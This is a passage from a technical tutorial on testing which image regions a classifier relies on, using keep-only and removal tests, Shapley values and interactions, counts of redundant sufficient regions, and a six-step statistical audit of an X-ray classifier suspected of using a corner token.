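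Kelly and Chockler prove a general rule about such cases. Suppose that once the visible part of a picture produces the original answer, revealing more never changes it. Then every sufficient region overlaps every necessary region, because a removal that leaves any sufficient region untouched can't change the answer. If a picture has two separate sufficient regions, the researcher therefore has to remove part of each to change the answer. Real networks don't always meet the condition, as the ladybug briefly classified as a newt showed, so the rule is only a guide for them.

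### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's reward among the players. In a region test, the regions are the players. Let v(S) be the accuracy, in points above guessing, when only the regions in the set S are visible. With n regions, the value of region i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. This is the same as revealing the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much region i adds. The values of all the regions add up to the total reward, a property that *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) lists among the most relevant.

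In the example with two marks, whichever corner comes first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing. Each corner comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is (40 + 0)/2 = 20. This correctly shows that the marks matter, whereas blanking one corner at a time gave both corners zero.

It doesn't show how they matter. The table gives three classifiers with the same Shapley values, in points of accuracy.

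| Classifier | First mark alone | Second mark alone | Both marks | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either mark is enough | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | −40 |
| The marks add up | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Both marks are needed | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | +40 |

The last column is the Shapley interaction, which for two regions is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

As *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) explains, a negative value indicates redundancy and a positive one indicates that the regions complement each other.

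Even the interaction can mislead, because two inputs that can replace each other can have the same interaction as a pair in which one input switches the other off (Oh, 2026, *How do features act in an individual prediction?*). Suppose a classifier responds to a mark on the left only if the right side of the picture is bright. In one picture the mark is present but the right side is dark, so the response is 0. If the fill is bright, keeping only the left side produces a response of 1, while keeping only the right side, or neither, produces 0. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. If the picture instead has two marks and either is enough to produce a response of 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

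Oh separates the two cases by running the model in four states, which for an image region would be the whole picture, the region alone, the picture without the region, and the fully masked picture. The region is redundant if the rest of the picture can produce the response without it; otherwise, something else in the picture has switched off the region's effect. Oh tested the method on tabular data, not images, but a keep-only test and a removal test with the usual baselines already provide all four results.

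Shapley values also depend on three choices that are easy to overlook.

The first is the reward. In the example with score 3o + w, the corner's value is (30 + 0)/2 = 15 points of accuracy, and the object's is (40 + 10)/2 = 25. The corner gets more than a third of the credit even though blanking it never changes an answer. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are known. If the reward is the raw score instead of accuracy, the corner gets w, the object gets 3o, and their interaction is zero.

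The second choice is how to divide the picture. If the researcher splits one of the two marked corners in half and each half still shows a usable mark, there are three regions with a value of 13.3 each. The untouched corner's value falls from 20 to 13.3 although the classifier has not changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) warns that the choice of what counts as a player (here, a region) can change the explanation in this way.

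The number of regions also determines the amount of computation, because n regions have 2ⁿ possible combinations. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) includes exact values for a vision transformer with each picture divided into a 4 by 4 grid, which gives 65,536 combinations per picture. With 196 patches, an exact calculation is impossible, so researchers have to sample the combinations.

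The third choice, as in any removal test, is what to fill the removed regions with. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) avoids this choice for vision transformers by masking the attention to hidden patches.

Their results also show that the regions with the highest Shapley values can make a poor set. They revealed only 4% of the patches in ImageNet pictures that a network had classified correctly. Accuracy was 25% with the patches that had the highest Shapley values, and 90% when they instead added, at each step, the patch that most raised confidence given those already visible. Highly ranked patches often repeat each other's information, much like the two marks. But part of the gap arises because the second method directly searches for patches that make the network confident.

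### Pictures with several sufficient regions

Overlapping cues are common in photographs. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet validation picture into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for the smallest sets of cells that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's confidence. Ten cells (about a fifth of the area) or fewer were enough for 80% of the pictures.

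They also counted how many sufficient sets each picture has when the sets can't share a cell. Their widest search found an average of 1.87 per picture, and most often two. Another table reports that 79% of pictures have exactly one. These results can't both be true of the same pictures, so the study is better evidence that such sets exist than of how common they are.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) report more consistent counts in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Their program, MULTEX, moves a circular "searchlight" over the picture, blanks everything outside it, and looks for places where the network still gives its original label. It then trims each region and keeps a set of regions that don't overlap. The table, calculated from their published counts, shows what percentage of about 3,920 ImageNet pictures had at least two separate sufficient regions.

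| Network | Same label and at least 90% of the confidence | Same label only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 47.7 | 91.5 |
| ConvNeXt (large) | 12.7 | 97.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 5.4 | 31.4 |

How common redundancy is therefore depends on how it is defined. For ConvNeXt, almost every picture has two regions that produce the right label, but few have two that also preserve the confidence. Large regions also leave less room for a second one, so a low count doesn't prove that the network combines the whole scene. Some of the regions counted in the last column may have qualified by chance, as with the best of 324 crops.

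A search that stops at the first sufficient region in a picture can miss a serious error. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the sufficient regions overlapped the racket. A third showed part of the player's shorts, and ResNet50's confidence was slightly higher for this region (0.25) than for the other two (about 0.23).

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used the 7 by 7 grid to compare network designs. Some networks were more "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several small groups of cells is enough for a confident prediction. Others were more "compositional", meaning that many cells each add a little to the confidence. Blanking a single cell may have little effect on either kind, because a disjunctive network can still use another group and a compositional network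 loses only a small contribution.

To measure the second kind of behaviour, they removed cells from each sufficient set and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the full picture's confidence. ResNet50 had about 297 such subsets per picture, and Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,268. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Swin-T's sufficient sets were larger, and larger sets have many more subsets.

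A better-controlled comparison used two versions of ConvNeXt that differed in how they rescale their internal values. Their sufficient sets were almost equal in number and average size, but the version with batch normalization, the method most older convolutional networks use, had 673 such subsets, while the other had 3,090. Architectural details can therefore change how a network responds to a removal test, even if the cues in the pictures are the same.

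People also find it hard to predict the effects of redundancy. Shitole and colleagues asked participants which of two partly hidden pictures would get the higher confidence. Those who had seen a diagram of several sufficient sets, and of what happens when cells are missing, got 8.6 out of 10 questions right, compared with 5.3 or 5.4 for those who had seen an ordinary heat map of important areas. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary by the same group, reports that heat maps were no better than no explanation.

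### What each test predicts

One test is rarely enough to tell which explanation is right, so the table lists the result that each test should give under each explanation, for a model that relies on only one cue. The region under test contains the mark or, in the third row, the object. "Falls" means that macro recall drops towards 1/K, and by more than it does for control regions. The order reversal here leaves the position codes in their slots, so it rotates the layout by 180 degrees. A dagger marks results that depend on the model's training or architecture.

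| The model relies on | Keep-only | Removal | Mirror reversal | Order reversal of a forward-trained model | Matched reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mark at a fixed place | High if the region stays in place, lower if enlarged † | Falls | Falls, unless training included mirrored copies † | Falls † | Little change |
| A mark wherever it appears | High, unless enlargement makes the mark unfamiliar † | Falls | Little change, but may fall for lettering † | Little change if the mark fits in one patch † | Little change |
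| The object's position | High if the object stays in place, near chance if enlarged | Falls, unless the hole shows where the object was | Falls if left and right matter, not if only height does | Depends on which positions go with which class † | Little change |
| Statistics of the whole image, such as average colour | Above chance if the region resembles the rest † | Little change for a small region | Little change | Little change † | Little change |

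The last column is the same in every row, so a matched reversal can't separate these explanations. The one in PaperScorer had this problem.

Mirroring and order reversal aren't interchangeable as tests of a trained model. For the network that classified stars and moons, mirroring would expose the location rule, but order reversal would miss it. Reversing the order rotates the layout by 180 degrees, which moves a star from the top right to the bottom left. Stars also belong in that quarter, so the rule would still classify every picture correctly.

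A mirror test can't separate the first two rows if training included mirrored copies. Moving the mark to a corner where it never appeared in training is a more direct test. For the third row, the researcher needs to check whether the model is using the blanked area itself. A black box over each object is in the same place as the object and can give the model just as much information, so it is better to blank the whole area where objects can appear.

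All of these predictions change if there is a second cue. If a copy of the mark appears elsewhere in the picture, "falls" in the removal column becomes "little change". The researcher therefore has to alter suspected cues both separately and together. *MiMu* (2025) did this using test pictures with a random background, a random watermark, or both. Its results suggest that the model relied more on the backgrounds than on the watermarks.

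### An audit in six steps

Suppose a researcher has 400 test scans from different patients and suspects that an X-ray classifier uses a metal token in the top left corner.

1. **State the rival explanations before testing.** The classifier might use the token, react to any hole, or go by the brightness of the whole scan. The researcher writes down what each explanation predicts and which result would count against it. It also helps to train a second classifier to recognise the token and check that the test catches it. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) shows why. Its researchers fixed a rule for valid results in advance, and their first audit failed it, because one control classifier didn't respond as expected to the feature it was meant to detect. They traced the failure to the control's training labels, in which only 41 of 33,126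 images clearly had the feature. They then redesigned the controls, fixed a new rule before the next runs, and passed.

2. **Blank control regions of equal area.** The other three corners are natural choices here. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that a larger mask may remove several features at once, while a smaller one can give unstable results, so regions of different sizes aren't comparable. A simple control can be surprisingly strong. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), always choosing the centre of the picture located edited areas about as well as the best heat-map method, and the centre's advantage depended on the size of the edit. If two regions may carry the same cue, the researcher also blanks both together and compares the result with blanking two control regions.

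3. **Compare the same images in pairs.** Suppose the classifier gets 20 scans right with a control corner blanked but wrong with the token's corner blanked, and 6 scans the other way round. The other 374 scans don't help to decide between the corners. If the choice of corner made no difference, each of the 26 scans would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.9% of the time. *endoExplain* (2026) uses exact paired tests of this kind on colonoscopy images. It also cautions that its error bars may be too narrow, because it had no patient identifiers and some frames may be related.

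4. **Repeat over training seeds.** The paired test covers chance in the choice of scans, not in training. If the claim is about a dataset or a training method, the researcher trains several classifiers from different random starts and compares the effect with the variation between them. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), the best and worst hyperspectral classifiers differed by 0.173 in macro F1, while the average variation between seeds was 0.0157, so chance in training can't explain the gap. If the claim is about one deployed classifier, retraining isn't needed, but the result applies only to that classifier.

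5. **Correct for the number of regions tried.** With 16 independent tests and a 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The Holm correction, which endoExplain also uses, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, and stops at the first failure. A p-value of 0.009 is convincing if the researcher named the token's corner in advance and made only one comparison. It isn't if that corner was the best of 16, because the first threshold is 0.003. Testing every pair of regions for redundancy adds another 120 comparisons. Another option is to choose the region on half of the scans and test it on the other half.

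6. **Confirm the result on data where the cue no longer predicts the label.** *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a patch to some of the dog pictures in a training set and then pasted it onto ships in the test set. As the share of training dogs with the patch rose, accuracy fell both on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. For the X-ray classifier, the equivalent is a set of scans in which the token is equally common among patients with and without pneumonia.

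*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that setting two cues against each other, as this last test does, shows which one the classifier follows but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The classifier with score 3o + w would keep its 90% accuracy even if the corner cue were wrong in every picture. The confirmation set should therefore include some scans in which the disease is hard to see, because a weak cue is most likely to decide the answer in those scans.
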